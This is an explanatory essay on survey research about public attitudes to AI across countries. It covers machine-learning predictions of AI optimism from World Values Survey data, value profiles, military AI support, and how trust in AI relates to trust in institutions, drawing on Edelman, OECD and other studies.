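*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 country samples, including Bangladesh, Egypt, Nigeria, Japan, Sweden and the United States, but not China or India. Fieldwork began in 2024 in 16 countries and in 2025 in the other eight.

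The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which measures optimism about AI, not trust or use. In response, 19,389 people said "good", 14,414 said "bad", and 4,730 said they had never heard of AI. Most of the rest didn't know. Flanders and Nungsari analysed only those who chose good or bad, 57% of whom had a favourable view after weighting.

Many models of public attitudes predict one opinion about AI from another. Edelman, for example, found that people who trust AI are, unsurprisingly, more likely to be enthusiastic about it. Flanders and Nungsari instead used 287 items about people's other beliefs and circumstances. They removed country, language and ethnicity so that the model couldn't simply rely on national differences, such as Indonesians' favorable view of AI.

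Flanders and Nungsari used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. One tree might split people by education and then by age, and make a prediction for each group. Each later tree is trained to reduce the remaining errors. They trained the model on 64% of the respondents, tuned it on 16% and tested it on the remaining 20%, and they did this with three random splits.

Given one randomly chosen person with a favourable view of AI and one with an unfavourable view, the model gave the favourable person the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's wider beliefs therefore partly predict their view of AI.

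The question of whether science and technology make the world better or worse contributed by far the most to the model's predictions. Removing it lowered the score only from 76.9% to 74.7%, probably because answers to related questions can partly replace it. Openness to letting experts make decisions, a university education, using email and a positive view of immigration also predicted a favourable view. Confidence in government sometimes predicted a less favourable view after the model accounted for the other variables.

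Flanders and Nungsari then built ten models for each country. The science question was among the ten strongest predictors in at least one model in all 24 countries, and in at least half of the models in 20 of them. No other question ranked in the top ten that often in more than five countries.

None of this establishes that optimism about science causes people to like AI. Email use also improves the model's predictions, but giving someone an email account would hardly change their mind about AI. It probably improves them because email users differ from other people in education, age and much else. Attitudes to AI could also affect optimism about science, since a person who is impressed by a chatbot may conclude that technology is improving the world. And someone who tends to give positive answers will give them to both questions. Flanders and Nungsari argue that the two questions measure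 different things, because AI raises particular worries about jobs, surveillance and control. That is true, but AI is still a technology, so part of the link follows almost by definition.

### Eleven value profiles

Flanders and Nungsari also sorted the respondents into 11 groups whose members have similar values and social positions. They did not use the AI question to form the groups, so any difference between the groups in views of AI is not a product of the sorting method. The group descriptions below simplify theirs.

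| Value profile | Share of sample (%) | Say AI is good for humanity (% of those who chose good or bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, less confident in institutions | 9.3 | 62.2 |
| Religious and traditional, active in associations, better off | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| Religious mainstream, well connected to news and institutions | 12.7 | 60.6 |
| Strict personal morality, few resources, in favour of redistribution | 18.4 | 60.3 |
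| Tolerant of some rule-breaking but in favour of tough order | 5.1 | 59.0 |
| Trusting of institutions, active in civic life | 7.7 | 56.4 |
| Moderately secular, liberal and open | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| Highly secular, liberal and open to outsiders | 9.9 | 54.1 |
| Disadvantaged, little involved in public life | 8.3 | 53.1 |
| Closed to immigrants and other outsiders | 4.9 | 51.1 |
| Religious and strict about family morality, but not authoritarian | 8.8 | 49.1 |

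No single worldview goes with favourable attitudes to AI in these results. Religious groups rank both near the top and at the very bottom in how favourable they are to AI, so the usual contrast between modern enthusiasts and traditional sceptics doesn't hold. The group with distinctively high trust in institutions ranks in the middle, below a group with relatively little confidence in them.

Although the highest and lowest profiles are 13 points apart, the profiles account for only 0.7% of the variation in people's views of AI, so knowing someone's profile hardly helps to predict their answer. The boundaries between profiles are also uncertain, because many people were grouped differently when Flanders and Nungsari repeated the sorting with different technical settings.

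### Composition and structure

Average attitudes can differ between countries for two reasons. The countries may have different shares of the same kinds of people (a difference in composition), or the same trait may be linked to different attitudes in different countries (a difference in structure).

Support for AI can differ between two countries because one has more people who are optimistic about science (composition) or because optimism is more strongly linked to liking AI in one of them (structure). Suppose 60% of people in country A are optimists, and 70% of them like AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 58% of the country likes AI. Country B has the same rates within each group, but only 30% of its people are optimists, so the national figure is 49%. Country C has the same share of optimists as A, but only 55% of them like AI, compared with 40% of everyone else, so its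 national figure is also 49%. If optimism caused people to like AI, a campaign that made the same share of people optimistic in each country would raise support for AI twice as much in B as in C.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested both possibilities for military AI. Its survey, which Ipsos ran online in January 2026, covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, which was rated least appropriate in every country.

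Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, similar to what Bautista and colleagues found for worry about jobs. Accounting for individual attitudes reduced this between-country variance by 48%. Roughly half of the national differences therefore arose because countries had different shares of people who see AI as beneficial or who accept the use of military force.

On the seven-point scale, a typical country was about 0.28 points from the overall average before this adjustment and 0.20 points after it. The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society, so the study partly explains one opinion about AI with another. It doesn't explain why that belief is more common in some countries.

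Jungherr and colleagues also found that distrust of Russia went with support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but not clearly elsewhere. Trust in the United States went with support among Americans and Britons. These associations were small. In Spain, going from complete trust in Russia to complete distrust corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 points in support. In every country, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they didn't want their own country to lack a powerful technology that its rivals have.

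The structural differences in Flanders and Nungsari's data are larger, probably because the countries they studied are more varied. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values, again without using the AI question.

| Country group | AI is good for humanity (% of those who chose good or bad) | Rise in favourable views with each standard deviation of science optimism (points) |
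|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7 | no clear link |
| Mixed: ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa | 57.3 | 8.0 |
| Secular: ten countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States | 61.0 | 14.3 |

(A standard deviation is a measure of how far answers typically spread around the average.)

Optimism about science is the best predictor of individual views of AI, but it predicts the wrong order for the country groups. The four religious-traditional countries are the least optimistic about science and the most favourable to AI. Within these countries, optimism about science also has no clear link with views of AI. Flanders and Nungsari tested their model on each of 24 countries after training it on the other 23. These four were the only countries where it did little better than guessing. People there may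 judge AI by different standards, or many may know little about it and answer more or less at random, which would weaken any link.

This survey also casts doubt on the idea that poorer countries are more positive about AI. The secular group, which contains most of the rich countries, is more favourable than the mixed group. When the total includes people who had never heard of AI, the secular group is the most favourable, at roughly 57%, followed by about 54% in the religious-traditional group and 50% in the mixed group. Like Pew's results, these figures suggest that online panels exaggerate enthusiasm in poorer countries.

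### Is trust in AI just trust in institutions?

People who trust their government, companies and media may extend that trust to AI without thinking much about the technology. If so, surveys of trust in AI would mostly measure people's existing trust in institutions.

Edelman's yearly Trust Index allows a rough test. *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) reports the index for 28 countries. Edelman interviewed about 1,200 people online in each country in October and November 2025. Respondents rated how much they trusted business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations to do what is right, and the index is the average of the percentages who trusted each one. Edelman also polled people about AI in five of these countries at nearly the same time.

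| Country | Trust Index | Trust AI (%) | Index minus average (54.2) | AI trust minus average (52.2) | Product of the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80 | 87 | +25.8 | +34.8 | 898 |
| Brazil | 56 | 67 | +1.8 | +14.8 | 27 |
| United States | 47 | 32 | −7.2 | −20.2 | 145 |
| United Kingdom | 44 | 36 | −10.2 | −16.2 | 165 |
| Germany | 44 | 39 | −10.2 | −13.2 | 135 |

The products add up to 1,370. The squared differences add up to 929 for the index and 2,275 for trust in AI. The correlation is therefore 1,370 ÷ √(929 × 2,275), or about 0.94.

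That correlation is very high, but it comes from only five countries. Even if they were a random selection, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1. China alone accounts for two thirds of the total. Among the United States, Britain and Germany, the order is reversed, with Americans trusting institutions slightly more and AI slightly less, although the differences in the index are within the margin of error.

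Both sets of figures also come from the same pollster and use the same rating scale, so they could correlate simply because people in some countries give higher ratings. Suppose half the people in every country truly trust institutions and half trust AI, with no connection between the two. If 40% of the doubters in some countries give a high rating anyway, both figures will be 70% in those countries and 50% elsewhere, and the two will seem closely related. Edelman could check for this because it also asks about airlines, hotels and fashion companies on the same scale. If trust in airlines predicts a country's trust in AI as well as trust in institutions does, the correlation has little to do with institutions.

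The panels could have a similar effect if they reach too many richer people in poorer countries, which would raise both the index and measured trust in AI. Across the 28 countries, the index is 65 among the richest quarter of respondents and 50 among the poorest quarter. In Nigeria, the figures are 85 and 59. Richer people also tend to trust AI more.

Japan provides a check, since it has the lowest index of all 28 countries (38). The straight line that best fits the other five countries predicts that about 28% of Japanese people trust AI. Edelman's AI poll did not cover Japan, but in the Melbourne study 28% of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI systems. The exact match is luck, because the Melbourne question gave quite different results from Edelman's in other countries, including China. But Japan still ranks near the bottom, as the theory predicts.

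The Melbourne figures allow a comparison across more countries without relying on one pollster. Edelman's previous index dates from October and November 2024, when the Melbourne survey was just starting. The correlation between the two is 0.83 across 14 of the countries that both cover. (The 14 are the six above plus Canada, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.) Much of this correlation comes from the gap between emerging economies, which are high on both measures, and advanced economies, which are low on both. The correlation is 0.55 within the seven emerging economies and 0.65 within the seven advanced ones, but with so few countries, either result could be due to chance.

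Which institution people trust seems to matter. In the same 14 countries, trust in AI has a correlation of 0.92 with trust in business but only 0.57 with trust in government. In late 2024, for example, only 44% of Nigerians in Edelman's survey trusted their government, but 77% trusted business, and 79% in the Melbourne study were willing to trust AI. A habit of giving high ratings can't easily explain this difference, because it should raise trust in government as much as trust in business. A plausible explanation is that people associate AI with the companies that sell it. But among the seven advanced economies, trust in AI correlates more strongly with trust in government (0.66) than with trust in business (0.44), so the pattern may not hold in a larger set of countries.

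Changes over time suggest that trust in AI depends on more than general trust. In the year to autumn 2025, trust in AI rose much faster than the index in China, Germany and Britain, where the latter gained only 3, 3 and 1 points respectively. In Japan, trust in the AI brands that Morning Consult tracks also grew while the index barely moved. General trust may help to set a country's initial level of trust in AI, but something else must have caused these increases. People also distinguish AI from the industry that makes it. In Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), 76% of people across the countries surveyed trusted technology companies to do what is right, but only 49% trusted AI.

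### Larger studies of trust, income and values

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has run a larger test on a narrower subject, the use of AI by governments. In its 2025 survey, people said how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, such as cutting costs, protecting personal data and treating people fairly. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 35% were confident of none of the six, while 22% were confident of five or six.

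People who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI than other people. But countries with high trust in government were not reliably more optimistic than countries with low trust. In Norway and Iceland, where trust in public institutions is usually high, more than 40% of people had low confidence. South Koreans were notably positive, although Edelman finds that fewer than half of them trust their institutions.

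This fits fairly well with the strong correlation in Edelman's figures, despite the apparent contradiction, because the OECD survey leaves out China, India and the Gulf states, which have the highest scores on Edelman's index. Without the contrast between them and the rich democracies, much of the correlation across countries disappears.

The OECD also fitted a model that included people's circumstances and many opinions about government. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was the strongest predictor of optimism, stronger than general trust in the national government or the civil service. This result is partly circular, since someone who expects good regulation of new technology will naturally expect the government to handle AI well.

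People with less education and people with financial worries were also less positive. Among people with less education, 42% were confident of none of the outcomes, compared with 28% of the highly educated. Age differences show most clearly that attitudes to AI don't simply reflect trust in government. Older people trust their governments slightly more than younger people do, yet the share who were confident of none of the outcomes rose from 24% among those under 30 to 41% among those aged 50 and over.

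Flanders and Nungsari make the broadest attempt to separate trust from resources and values, by putting them all into one model and comparing people within the same country. With science optimism, education, income and moral values held constant, people who saw their institutions as honest and competent were still more favourable to AI in the mixed and secular groups of countries. They also describe an earlier study by Rice and Wu (2025) of 32,330 people in 20 economies, which found that trust in institutions, support for science, education, religiosity and awareness of AI were all related to opinion. Most of the effects were small, and meaningful differences between the economies remained. Trust in institutions therefore seems to have a modest link of its own with individuals' attitudes to AI. Separating it from income and culture is much harder when comparing countries, because rich countries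 tend to differ from poor ones in both trust and culture.

Some people may welcome AI because they trust the institutions that will control it, and others because they distrust the people it would replace. Flanders and Nungsari cite a study of online content moderation by Molina and Sundar (2024), who found that distrust of other people can go with greater trust in AI, as it may in Japan and South Korea. If both kinds of people are common, these opposite effects of trust will partly cancel out, and the average link between institutional trust and attitudes to AI will look weaker than it is for either group. An experiment could separate the two effects by describing the same AI system to everyone, but telling a random half that it advises a public official and the other half that it replaces one.
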